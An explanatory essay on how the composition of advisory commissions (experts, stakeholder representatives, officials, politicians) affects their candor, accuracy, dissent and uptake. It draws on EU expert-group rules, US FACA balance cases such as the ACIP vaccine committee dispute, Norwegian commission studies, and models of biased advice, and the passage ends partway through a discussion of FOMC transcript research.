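# How the membership of advisory commissions shapes their advice on fast-moving technologies

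## What advisory commissions are and who sits on them

Governments that face an unfamiliar technology often appoint an advisory commission, a group of people who study a question and recommend what to do but have no power to decide. The people who understand a new technology best often build or sell it, so they stand to gain or lose from the advice they give. The patients, workers or consumers whom the technology will affect have good reason to want a say, but they may not understand how it works. The official who chooses the members can favour either group, look for knowledgeable people with no stake (if there are any), or appoint some of each.

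That choice may affect how frankly members speak, whether their report describes the technology accurately, whether disagreement is recorded, and whether anyone acts on the advice. These effects are hard to prove because officials usually choose members with some idea of the advice they want. If a minister who hopes for a cautious report appoints cautious people and gets one, the report reflects the minister's wishes, and a researcher can learn little from it about what the same mix of seats would produce under someone else. This is a selection effect, meaning that an apparent effect of membership really reflects why those members were chosen.

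### Commissions and their neighbours

An advisory commission may be called a committee, council, panel, task force or expert group. Some bodies with "commission" in their names are not advisory. For example, the European Commission is the executive of the European Union, and regulatory commissions in the United States usually hold administrative authority over a field of policy.

US law does not define a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as an independent body of several members that Congress sets up for a limited time to advise or commemorate. The body must also report to Congress, and Congress must appoint at least some of its members. By this definition, Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989. Those that advise on policy can publish recommendations but cannot carry them out, and Congress usually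 has no duty to reply.

Other advisory bodies are permanent. The UK's Human Genetics Commission, set up in 1999, was a standing adviser to ministers. The European Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, which answered an inquiry the EU's ombudsman opened in 2024, counts around 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups. None of them makes binding decisions.

Parliamentary committees also investigate and make recommendations, but their members are elected politicians. In *Contributions of Commissions of Inquiry to Policy Analysis*, the Canadian political scientist Aucoin (1990) argued that these committees are a poor substitute for commissions because party discipline constrains them, most of their members lack the competence to lead an analysis, and when they do set party aside, the subject is usually far from the government's main business. His argument relies on the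 strict party discipline of Canada's parliament, so it is weaker where legislators vote more freely.

The US National Academies convene leading researchers to answer questions of science and policy. Every member of their study committees serves as an individual expert, not as the representative of an organisation or interest group. An official who wants a trade union or an industry association to sign the advice therefore needs a different kind of body.

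### Why governments appoint them

Governments appoint commissions to learn facts, settle a conflict, lend authority to a plan, or delay a decision, and they choose different members for each purpose.

The reason officials give most readily for creating a commission is to learn facts. Legislators and their staff may lack the knowledge a complex subject requires, and a commission can give that subject its full attention. This motive favours appointing experts. Aucoin added that commissions can be more independent than a government's own analysts and also look more independent, which matters when the public distrusts the department in charge.

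When the problem is a conflict, the official needs people whom the opposing sides will accept. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, most legislators agreed that some military bases should close, but each wanted to protect the one at home. Five times between 1988 and 2005, Congress authorised a commission to draw up a list of closures, then considered the list under special rules that prevented bargaining over individual bases. Interest groups can also help to settle conflicts. *Expertisation or greater representation?* (Christensen and Hesstvedt, 2018), a study of Norwegian commissions, describes their relationship with the government as an exchange in which the groups get access to policy while it is still being formed and the government gets information and political support.

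A government that already has a plan may want a commission to lend it authority. Well-known members can pass on some of their prestige to what they recommend, and Christensen and Hesstvedt note that politicians use expert knowledge to argue for positions they already hold. Other governments want time, and Aucoin listed delay first among his reasons for commissions, since a commission lets a government postpone a decision without being accused of doing nothing. The encyclopedia entry *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* includes both legitimizing action and delaying it among the purposes of commissions on the ethics of medicine and biology.

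Officials seldom announce these last two motives, which makes it harder to judge whether a commission succeeded. A sponsor may get exactly what it wanted from a report that is ignored, and a commission's recommendations may quickly become law without having changed anyone's mind.

### The kinds of member

Five kinds of member are common on advisory commissions. Personal-capacity experts are appointed for their knowledge and answer to no outside organisation. Stakeholder representatives speak for organisations or groups that the advice will affect, such as companies, unions or consumer bodies. Lay members have no specialist knowledge of the subject and take no instructions from an organisation, and they bring the judgement of ordinary citizens. The other two kinds are officials from the civil service and politicians from elected office.

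Officials are included because they know what a government can carry out. Aucoin wanted commissions to combine experienced administrators with outsiders who are free of the department's habitual approach, among both the commissioners and their staff. Politicians connect a commission to the people who will vote on the result, and some US statutes reserve seats for members of Congress.

A Norwegian commission can include civil servants, academics, interest group representatives and politicians. A mixed commission is one in which experts and stakeholder representatives sit together and sign one report.

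### The seat and the person

A member's role on a commission is separate from their expertise. For example, a government could appoint a toxicologist who works for a chemical company either to give her own scientific judgement or to speak for chemical manufacturers. She knows the same toxicology in both roles, but whom she is supposed to serve and what she must disclose are different.

The EU has written this distinction into its procedures. Under the European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), each member has a type:

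- Type A: individuals who sit in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest.
- Type B: individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share, such as that of small businesses, and not any single organisation.
- Type C: organisations, including companies, charities, trade unions, universities and law firms, which send a representative.
- Type D: national, regional or local authorities of the member states.
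- Type E: other public bodies, such as EU agencies, international organisations and the authorities of non-EU countries.

The letters do not indicate how much a member knows. A university is type C, like an oil company, while a professor from that university may be type A. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2026 establishing the Simplification Platform* (2026) set up the platform to find ways of cutting regulatory burdens. The platform has up to 15 seats for "individual experts", but each of them must represent a shared interest, which makes them type B.

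Only type A applicants must file a declaration of interests, on the reasoning that everyone else represents an interest that is already public. If officials find that a type A applicant has a conflict, they can reject the application, exclude the person from certain discussions, or offer a type B seat instead, after consulting the stakeholders concerned. The type B seat lets the public see which interest the member represents. But the member still has the same interest, and now takes full part in the drafting with no duty to declare it in detail.

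The United States makes a similar distinction between two categories of member. A special government employee (SGE) gives their own best judgement on behalf of the government and falls under federal ethics rules, usually including financial disclosure. A representative gives the view of an outside group and falls under none of those rules. The official summary *Advisory Committee Members* says representatives are expected to "represent a particular bias". Both can serve on committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires a fair balance of members.

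Agencies have not always used the categories honestly. In 2004 congressional auditors reported that some agencies had appointed people as "representatives" of technical fields such as biology and toxicology. Glynn (2004), then acting head of the government's ethics office, replied in the memorandum *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory* that a representative must speak for a group with a stake in the matter, and that nobody should be appointed as one purely for expertise. She was also concerned that some agencies had chosen the label mainly to spare members the disclosure forms. Agencies could not rely on a statute's wording either, because Congress might call members "representatives" of their colleagues and still intend them to serve as SGEs.

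Studies that classify members by their official labels repeat these errors. A committee of toxicologists could be recorded as a committee of interest groups. The labels also don't identify the members who matter most for a new technology, the interested experts. These are people with real technical knowledge who stand to gain or lose from the advice, or whose employers do. In the EU, such a person might hold a seat of type A (if officials judged the interest too small to matter), type B or type C. In Washington, the same person might be either an SGE or a representative.

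### What changes when the technology moves fast

An official who needs advice on an old technology can often find university scientists who know as much as the industry does. This is harder when firms hold most of the knowledge, and artificial intelligence is the clearest case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, companies now produce more than nine in ten notable AI models and disclose least about the most capable ones. Developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns. A professor without a company connection may be independent but lack the facts the commission needs.

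Most commissions review existing research and do little of their own. Aucoin complained that tight deadlines force them to work this way, and considered it a serious abuse when a government knew in advance that the subject needed original research. For a new technology, the research may not be settled or may not exist yet. Stanford HAI finds that technical progress in AI is outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it. When there is less evidence to review, a commission's report depends more on its members' judgement, and so on who they are.

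US commissions have had from less than six months to three years or more to report, and Norwegian commissions usually work for a year or longer. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) records that AI scores on one well-known coding test rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a year. A commission that collected its evidence at the start of that year and reported at the end would have published outdated figures.

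Appointing members can also use up a commission's time. In 1986 Congress created a board of legislators to oversee a new Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, but the board took more than two years to appoint the committee's members. The committee first met less than a week before its original expiry date, and it closed in 1989 without issuing a report, largely because of party conflict over abortion.

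### Four outcomes

Candor is the degree to which members tell the commission what they know and believe, even when their employers or the people who appointed them would not welcome it. Researchers can look for it in minutes, in interviews with former members, and in gaps between what members told the commission and what they wrote or said elsewhere. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, partly because officials believe that privacy encourages candor. The European Commission defended closed meetings to the ombudsman, arguing that the work needs mutual trust and that experts should be able to contribute freely. The Commission's register showed only 178 public meetings across all its groups since December 2017.

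Technical accuracy means how sound a report's factual claims and forecasts were on the evidence available at the time, and how well they held up. A researcher can check the claims against the studies that existed then and the forecasts against what later happened. Aucoin doubted that anyone could grade a commission's analysis objectively, since evaluators tend to favor work from their own school of thought. This is a good objection to scoring recommendations, which weigh one value against another, but a much weaker one to checking whether a stated fact was true.

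Disagreement counts as dissent only if it is recorded as a vote, a reservation or a minority statement, so a researcher can usually find it in the report or its annexes. The amount of recorded dissent depends partly on a group's rules. EU expert groups aim for consensus, but if they vote, members who opposed or abstained may attach a summary of their reasons. Members of the Simplification Platform do not need to agree because they can submit their views separately, so a lack of minority statements there would be weak evidence of agreement.

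Uptake is how far recommendations are adopted in law, regulation, budgets or practice. Researchers trace it by comparing each recommendation with what the government later did, though a match does not prove that the commission caused the action. The comparison is easier for committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on particular products, since they often vote on a specific question that the agency then decides. But in interviews for *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products*, a Federation of American Scientists project, committee members complained that the agency gave them no justification when it went against their vote.

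### The main commissions

The table lists the bodies that supply most of the evidence. The last row covers a whole national system, which is large enough for researchers to study statistically.

| Commission | Dates | Size | Appointer | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (US) | 1974–1978 | 11 | Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare | Researchers, doctors, lawyers, ethicists and public members |
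| President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine and research (US) | 1978–1983 | 11 | President | Doctors, researchers and members from other fields |
| Warnock committee on assisted reproduction (UK) | 1982–1984 | 15 | UK government | Medical and scientific experts with members from other fields; a philosopher as chair |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission (US) | 1995–2001 | Up to 18 | President | Scientists, doctors, ethicists, lawyers and public members |
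| President's Council on Bioethics (US) | 2001–2009 | Up to 18 | President | Scientists, doctors, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, NSCAI (US) | 2018–2021 | 15 | Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce | Technology executives, researchers and former officials |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, AI HLEG (EU) | 2018–2020 | 52 | European Commission | Mixed: academics, companies and civil society |
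| Norwegian Official Commissions | 1972–2016 (period studied) | More than 1,500 commissions of varying size | Cabinet or a ministry | Varies: civil servants, academics, interest groups and politicians |

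## What makes a commission balanced, and who chooses its members

Officials often call a commission balanced without saying which of at least four kinds of balance they mean. A commission has a balance of expertise if its members together know the fields that the question involves, and a balance of interests if each group that stands to gain or lose has a member on its side. Balance of values concerns what members think is right or worth a risk, and balance of party concerns which politicians they support.

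Correcting one imbalance in a commission can create another. Suppose a minister wants advice on whether to let farmers grow gene-edited crops, and has eleven seats to fill. She starts with a list of scientists from four fields, but six of them have research contracts with seed companies, and nobody on the list represents organic growers or consumers. She removes two geneticists and both toxicologists, all of whom have such contracts. Two organic growers and two consumer representatives take their seats, which leaves the commission without a toxicologist.

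| Kind of balance | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4 geneticists, 3 ecologists, 2 toxicologists, 2 economists | 2 geneticists, 3 ecologists, 2 economists, no toxicologist |
| Interests | 6 with seed-company contracts, nobody for growers or consumers | 2 with seed-company contracts, 2 organic growers, 2 for consumers |
| Values | 8 comfortable with gene-edited food, 3 opposed | 4 comfortable, 7 opposed |
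| Party | 3 from the governing party, 3 from the opposition | 1 from the governing party, 5 from the opposition |

The second list is fairer to the affected groups, but it includes nobody who can judge whether the food is safe to eat. The minister only wanted to deal with a conflict of interest, but she has also replaced a majority in favour of the crops with a majority against them and lost the even split between the parties. Adding seats would only partly help, because if she kept all the scientists and added the four newcomers, the members with seed-company contracts would outnumber the organic growers by three to one.

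Outsiders can check some kinds of balance more easily than others. A CV shows expertise, and a disclosure form shows at least some interests. Officials usually have to ask candidates about their values, and they can use the answers to pick people who agree with them.

### The American rule and the courts

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in "the points of view represented and the functions to be performed". Congress did not say which points of view count. An agency can interpret the phrase as requiring seats for affected groups, or it can cite the committee's technical function and appoint only specialists.

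The regulations under the Act support both readings. Federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a passage under which agencies should consider the groups a committee's recommendations might affect, and technical committees should include people with relevant qualifications. Agencies also had to write a membership balance plan whenever they set up or renewed a committee, until the government dropped that requirement in December 2025.

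Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), campaigners for food aid challenged a committee of business executives that was looking for savings in federal spending. The appeals court in Washington read the rule as protecting people directly affected by a committee's work, but accepted that a committee on cost control could consist of managers. Six years later the same court heard a complaint that a government committee on bacteria in food had scientists from industry, universities and government but no consumer advocate. The consumer groups lost, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. One thought the existing members could look after consumers' concerns, another thought courts had no standard by which to decide, and the third would have ruled for the consumer groups.

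A federal appeals court on the west coast took the "no standard" view in 2008, in a case about trade committees. The appeals court in Boston disagreed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), a case about an Environmental Protection Agency policy that kept scientists with agency research grants off the agency's committees. The court held that judges can review balance, but accepted that an agency may strike many different balances. The same year, a judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Judges who are willing to review balance give agencies wide discretion, but intervene when a committee is very lopsided.

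The latest test involves the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and began to appoint new ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 Judge Murphy ruled that they would probably win. He found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two recent arrivals whose qualifications he assumed. Six others, including a psychiatrist and an emergency physician, appeared to have no vaccine expertise. The remaining three had some relevant experience but, in his view, too little.

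Murphy relied on two different ideas of balance in this ruling. To decide whether the medical groups could sue, he followed the older cases, in which balance protects the people a committee affects. But he judged whether the committee was balanced by its members' expertise, reasoning that non-experts cannot reflect the range of views within an expert community they don't belong to. That reasoning makes sense for a committee whose charter demands knowledge of vaccines or immunization. It would not help a consumer group that wanted a seat among well-qualified scientists, as in the 1989 dispute.

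The government argued that the judge should remove only as many appointees as balance required. He was reluctant to choose members himself and thought that removing only some would amount to selecting a committee by veto, so he suspended all 13 challenged appointments and every vote those members had taken. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood Vaccination Schedule* (2026) emphasises that the order is preliminary. The full case is still to come.

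The government appealed the suspension of the members but not the suspension of the votes. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at the hearing in October 2026, the government's lawyer said the committee could not meet because Judge Murphy might block any new appointees too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. ACIP had not met since the March order. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the CDC had stopped making vaccine decisions. The policy questions raised in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) were still open on 10 November. The balance rule has so far led to the removal of an unbalanced committee, but no balanced committee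 has replaced it.

The balance rule might not cover ACIP. Federal law ties insurance coverage to the committee's recommendations, and in 2025 the Supreme Court said that a comparable health panel had stopped being advisory once Congress made its recommendations binding. In a *Scheduling Order*, Murphy (2026) asked both sides what this meant for ACIP. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups replied that the committee is still mainly advisory because its recommendations trigger coverage only after the CDC's director adopts them. If a court disagreed, committees with binding power would be exempt from the balance rule.

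### The European rules and the complaints behind them

In Europe the argument has mostly been about which interests are represented. Campaigners complained for years that business dominated the European Commission's expert groups. The best-known critic, ALTER-EU, a coalition of organizations that monitor lobbying, reported in 2013 that corporate interests held more seats on newly created expert groups than all other stakeholders combined. The European Parliament twice froze part of the budget for expert groups to force a change, and in 2014 the EU's ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission composed the groups.

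The rules the Commission adopted in 2016 respond to several of these complaints. Officials must normally recruit through public calls for applications, and organisations that want a seat must join the EU's register of lobbyists. The five member types and the declarations of interests address the complaint that people with industry ties had been sitting as independent experts. Officials need only aim, as far as possible, for a balanced representation of knowledge and interests, given the group's task.

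The rules set no quota, and it is not obvious what a quota should count. If a group on car emissions has six engineers from six manufacturers and one environmental campaigner, the campaigner is outnumbered, but the manufacturers may be rivals who disagree about the right standard, and a regulator may need to know how each company's engines work. Companies can also spare staff for unpaid meetings more easily, so an open call may attract mostly business applicants and produce a lopsided group even if the officials who read the applications are neutral.

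### What a member can represent

In *Fairly Balanced* (2008), the American political theorist Mark Brown examines the wording of FACA. Nobody elects the members of an advisory committee, so it is unclear in what sense they represent anyone. Brown uses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's distinction between interests, opinions and perspectives. An interest is what a person stands to gain or lose, and an opinion is a judgement about what should happen. A perspective is the set of questions and experiences that a person brings from a profession or social position, and people who share one can still reach different conclusions. Brown argues that committees should balance social and professional perspectives and leave the contest of interests and opinions to legislatures.

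A committee on vaccines might, on this view, need an epidemiologist, a nurse and a parent. The epidemiologist would ask how a disease spreads, the nurse how many families miss the second appointment, and the parent what happens if a child reacts badly. An official can notice that a committee lacks a nurse without asking how any nurse would vote. The view is attractive because it explains why a committee of technical experts can still be too narrow and gives officials no excuse to test members' politics.

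However, officials appoint individuals, who have opinions as well as perspectives. A health secretary who opposes routine vaccination could choose a paediatrician, a nurse and a parent who all share that view. The committee would then have the right perspectives and a predictable conclusion, and this would be hard to show if nobody may ask about opinions. Brown could answer that the appointment procedure should prevent this. The CDC used to invite nominations for ACIP widely, and a steering committee reviewed the candidates, in a process that took about two years. That answer seems right to me as institutional design, but it means that Brown's kind of balance depends on limits on whoever appoints the members.

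### How governments steer the commissions they appoint

Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, studied how Norwegian politicians and civil servants try to avoid advice they do not want. They interviewed 26 civil servants and academics about the methods used, then looked for the same patterns in data on more than 400 commissions active between 1990 and 2017. These commissions had about 4,000 members and 1,400 secretaries, the staff who support a commission's work.

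They reasoned that a politician who interferes with a commission already at work may lose what she wanted from it, which is advice that looks independent. Academic members do not owe their careers to the minister and can complain in public. Choosing sympathetic members and writing a narrow mandate at the start is more discreet. Civil servants can interfere later with less risk, since they can present their suggestions as practical knowledge of what a ministry could carry out.

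The evidence mostly supported Hesstvedt and Christensen's expectations. Politicians narrowed mandates and chose some experts for partisan reasons, but very rarely intervened once the work had begun. Civil servants did intervene, by sitting on the commission or serving in its secretariat. They also helped shape mandates and membership, which the researchers had expected them to rely on less. Both groups exerted the most control over commissions under the finance ministry and the least over those under the culture ministry.

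These findings make it hard to compare commissions by counting seats. Two commissions might each have five professors and four union officials, but one might have a broad mandate and its own staff while the other has a narrow mandate and a secretariat full of finance ministry economists. If their reports differ, the membership may not be the reason. However, the study shows which tools governments use, not how much those tools changed the advice. A finance ministry economist in the secretariat could be steering the report or only providing expertise on tax law.

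Party affiliation is easier to trace, at least in Norway, because the names of election candidates are public. *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, a December 2025 draft paper by Forum and Hesstvedt, checked 15,124 commission members against lists of candidates in local and national elections between 1972 and 2023. Earlier studies had recorded only the position a member held when appointed, so a professor who had once stood for a city council appeared only as a professor. The paper found that a quarter of members had a party affiliation, including some whom the government had appointed as independent experts.

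Governments have two reasons to appoint people from political parties. A government without a majority needs opposition votes, so it may invite opposition politicians to help write a proposal it will later bring to parliament. Governments may also appoint allies, either to control the advice or to reward their support. To separate these motives, Forum and Hesstvedt examined 1,639 commissions and tracked the seven parties that held office during the period. They compared the change in a party's presence when it entered government with the change in other parties' presence over the same time, a method known as difference-in-differences. This controls for lasting differences between parties, such as one party having more academics among its members.

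A party's presence on commissions broadly followed its share of seats in parliament, as the first motive would predict. But entering government also made a party's members more likely to get a place. This effect was larger for parties with stronger ideological preferences and for commissions appointed soon after a new cabinet took office. The draft is inconsistent about which parties affiliated members came from. According to its abstract, more came from governing parties than from the opposition, but according to its introduction, the two were equally common. This inconsistency does not affect the difference-in-differences result, which is about what changes when a party takes office.

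Norway has a strong tradition of a neutral civil service, so a partisan effect there suggests that other countries may have one too. I would be careful about the 25 percent figure, because someone who once agreed to fill a place on a local party list may have no loyalty to the minister who appoints them twenty years later. The study also measures only who gets appointed, not whether party members write different reports.

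### More professors on Nordic commissions

The membership of Nordic commissions has changed considerably over the past half-century. Organised interests, civil servants and politicians once used Norwegian commissions mainly to work out compromises. Research that Forum and Hesstvedt review has found that academics' share of seats has risen, while politicians' share has fallen and is now small.

The candidate lists give some reason to doubt that the commissions have become less political. A government that wants a particular answer can appoint a politician or a professor who holds that view, and a minister might well prefer the professor, who will look more independent. It is also hard to tell from the trend how academics affect advice, because over the same decades the problems became more technical, interest groups found other ways to lobby, and governments changed their reasons for appointing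 commissions. A report from 2015 may differ from one from 1975 for any of these reasons.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

A better test would change the members quickly and keep everything else the same. The replacement of ACIP in 2025 comes closer to this than almost any other case. Kennedy dismissed the whole committee on 9 June and announced the first new members two days later. The committee's purpose, to advise on the use of vaccines, stayed the same, and so did the laws that gave its recommendations force. (The comparison stops in 2026, when the committee received a new charter. In CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, critics warn about what it permits.)

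The new members soon voted to change long-standing advice:

- In June 2025 they recommended that makers of flu vaccines stop using thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September they voted to end the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children, and to leave the choice to a discussion between patient and doctor.
- In December they voted 8 to 3 that parents should decide individually whether to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B when the mother tests negative for the virus.

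The CDC adopted all three changes, and Murphy's order later suspended them. It also suspended a separate cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines, restoring the June 2024 schedule, according to Georgetown CCF.

Membership almost certainly mattered here, since it is very unlikely that the 17 dismissed members would have cast the same three votes within six months. Kennedy was a prominent critic of vaccines before he took office, and the medical groups argue that he picked people who shared his views. The new members therefore differed from the old ones in opinion as well as in expertise, and we can't tell from the votes alone which difference changed the results. The two differences may also be connected. If few vaccine specialists doubt the standard schedule, a secretary who wants members who doubt it will have to look mostly outside the field, and will end up with less expertise as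 a result.

The sequence of events also suggests that the secretary's preferences mattered independently of the committee. On 27 May 2025, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women without consulting the old committee, which was still in place. The CDC then moved children's COVID-19 shots from routine use to individual decisions, and in September the new committee voted for the same category. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, again without a committee recommendation for most of the changes.

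At the same time, Kennedy stopped medical societies from sending people to ACIP's working groups, as they had long done, saying they were special interest groups. The working groups review the evidence and draft the recommendations that the full committee votes on, so even an expert committee might have voted differently without those reviewers. He also shortened the selection process from about two years of nominations and vetting to less than four months. The old committee is not a neutral baseline either, since the same medical societies had been invited to suggest candidates for it.

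A researcher could check whether the new committee's members with vaccine experience were more likely to be among the three who voted no in December. This would at least compare people whom the same secretary had appointed to answer the same question. But eleven votes are very few, and the experts Kennedy chose may not resemble those he dismissed. Isolating the effect of expertise would require appointing specialists and non-specialists with similar prior views on vaccines, which no health secretary has a reason to do.

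## Candor: what members say and what they hold back

A commission's advice depends on how much its members are willing to share of what they know. Suppose a commission is drafting rules for a new kind of medical software, and one member works for the company that makes it. Her colleagues ask whether the software passed its safety tests. She answers, truthfully, that it passed every test the regulator requires, but doesn't mention that it failed two others that the company runs internally. She has been honest but not candid, because she said nothing false but left out what her colleagues most needed to know.

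Candor is also different from dissent. A member who tells the commission everything, loses the argument and signs the report anyway has been candid without dissenting. Another member might attach an angry minority statement that still leaves out her employer's test results.

Stakeholder representatives may have a further reason to hold back, since volunteering a fact that hurts their own group could seem disloyal.

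Economists have studied withholding and misleading separately. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier models of communication into two families. In one, advisers can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Colleagues who know that a company ran its own tests will then assume the worst if its employee refuses to show them the results. But when a few firms develop a new technology in private, colleagues often won't know that the tests exist, and the employee can stay silent without raising suspicion.

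### What a biased adviser will reveal

The other family of models assumes that nobody can check what the adviser says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser with a stake in the outcome will then reveal.

Suppose a minister must decide what share of a research budget to spend on a new technology. The right share depends on facts that only her adviser knows, and as far as she can tell, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her loss is the square of the distance between the share she spends and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The adviser is a scientist whose laboratory would receive some of the money. He wants her to spend slightly more than the right share, and the difference is his bias. With a bias of 0.1, he wants her to spend 0.4 when the right share is 0.3.

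The minister can't just ask a member for the number. If she believed whatever he said, he would say 0.4 when the truth was 0.3. If she allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, he would say 0.5, and she would have to subtract more, until she could learn nothing from his exact figures.

A vaguer question works better. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right share is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. If he says "low", the minister knows the right share is between 0 and 0.3, and spends the midpoint, 0.15. If he says "high", she spends 0.65. When the right share is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't mind which she chooses. When it is lower he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher he prefers 0.65. He therefore has no reason to lie, but he still keeps most of what he knows to himself.

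A dividing line at 0.5 would be more useful to the minister, but it would not work. She would spend either 0.25 or 0.75, and an adviser who knew that the right share was 0.45 would want her to spend 0.55. That is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he would say "high".

By the same reasoning, the share the adviser wants at any dividing line must be halfway between the midpoints of the intervals on either side, so the upper interval must be wider than the lower one by four times his bias. With a bias of 0.05, each interval must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, but four would need a total width of more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.1 only two fit, and with a bias of 0.25 the second interval would take up the whole range.

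| Adviser's bias | Most messages the minister can tell apart | Dividing lines | Minister's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | None | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. The minister could also ignore the adviser completely, which would leave the adviser with no reason to say anything useful.

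Crawford and Sobel showed that advice takes this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further conditions, advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. An official who can't find an expert without a stake therefore has good reason to look for one with a small stake.

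The adviser's bias hurts him too. Before he learns the facts, he, like the minister, would prefer the arrangement with the most intervals, because a badly informed minister makes large errors in both directions. Both might be better off if the adviser could prove his claims, such as by opening his laboratory's records.

The model leaves out much of what happens on a real commission, because it assumes that the minister knows the size of the adviser's bias, that he and the adviser meet only once, and that nobody else can correct the adviser. A scientist who will work with the same colleagues for two years has a reputation to protect, and some of those colleagues may know enough to notice when he misleads them. Nobody can say whether a particular shareholding amounts to a bias of 0.05 or 0.25, so although the model explains why a stake makes honest people vague, it can't predict how vague a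 given member will be.

### Two advisers who want opposite things

The minister can learn more by adding a second adviser with the opposite bias. Suppose this adviser also knows the right share but wants the minister to spend 0.1 less than that, because the money would come from the adviser's own programme. The minister asks the first adviser whether the right share is above 0.2, and the second whether it is below 0.8. Their answers place the right share in one of three bands, and the minister spends 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 accordingly.

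Neither adviser gains by giving a false answer. When the right share is 0.2, the first adviser wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. The same holds in reverse for the second adviser at 0.8. The minister's average squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.019, a drop of more than a third. Two advisers who both wanted her to overspend by 0.1 could not support three bands with one yes-or-no answer each, because each band would again have to be 0.4 wider than the last.

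In theory, the minister could even learn the exact share from two opposed advisers. She would have to threaten that, if they disagreed, she would make a decision that whoever had lied would regret, even if she couldn't tell which of them it was. That decision could be to spend the whole budget or none of it, and few ministers could make such a threat believable.

This result is the best theoretical argument for seating opposed interests together, but it depends on both advisers knowing the facts. If a company engineer knows how a system behaves and a consumer representative does not, the representative's answers add nothing to the engineer's. Rival companies may be equally well informed, and their biases point in opposite directions on a question such as whose product is safer. But they probably lean the same way on whether to regulate the industry at all. The result also depends on the advisers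 not making a deal with each other, and members who have to sign one report have an obvious reason to make one.

### Does publicity make members less frank?

Like the European Commission, Alan Greenspan defended closed meetings as a way to protect frankness. As chairman of the US Federal Reserve, he told the House Banking Committee that members of the Fed's interest-rate committee tested new ideas on each other and rejected many of them, and that many members changed their views as they listened. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2014) notes that some policymakers accept the need for accountability but believe that too much transparency makes such meetings less useful.

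That committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), later provided a way to test the claim. It consists of the Fed's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, with the presidents taking turns voting. In 1993 it decided to start releasing transcripts of its meetings five years after each meeting. Because transcripts of earlier meetings also existed, researchers could compare how members spoke when they expected privacy with how they spoke once they knew the transcripts would be made public.

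In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) modeled committee members who care about how outsiders judge their ability. Such a member might object freely in private but hesitate to do so on a public record. Meade and Stasavage then examined what members had said about the chairman's proposals and how they had voted. They found that after 1993 members were less willing to voice disagreement and less likely to object to a proposal aloud and then vote for it. Objecting aloud before voting in favor is useful because the chairman hears the objection and the committee can still act together.

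In a column for the economics site VoxEU, the same researchers added that members often interrupted each other and made unplanned remarks before 1993. After that, they brought more prepared statements, which the researchers thought might mean less real deliberation.

Hansen and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2018 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used software to sort the words in transcripts from Greenspan's chairmanship into topics. They reasoned that publicity could make members prepare more carefully, which they called discipline, or avoid standing out, which they called conformity. They expected both effects to be stronger for newer members, who have more of a reputation to build, so they compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993.

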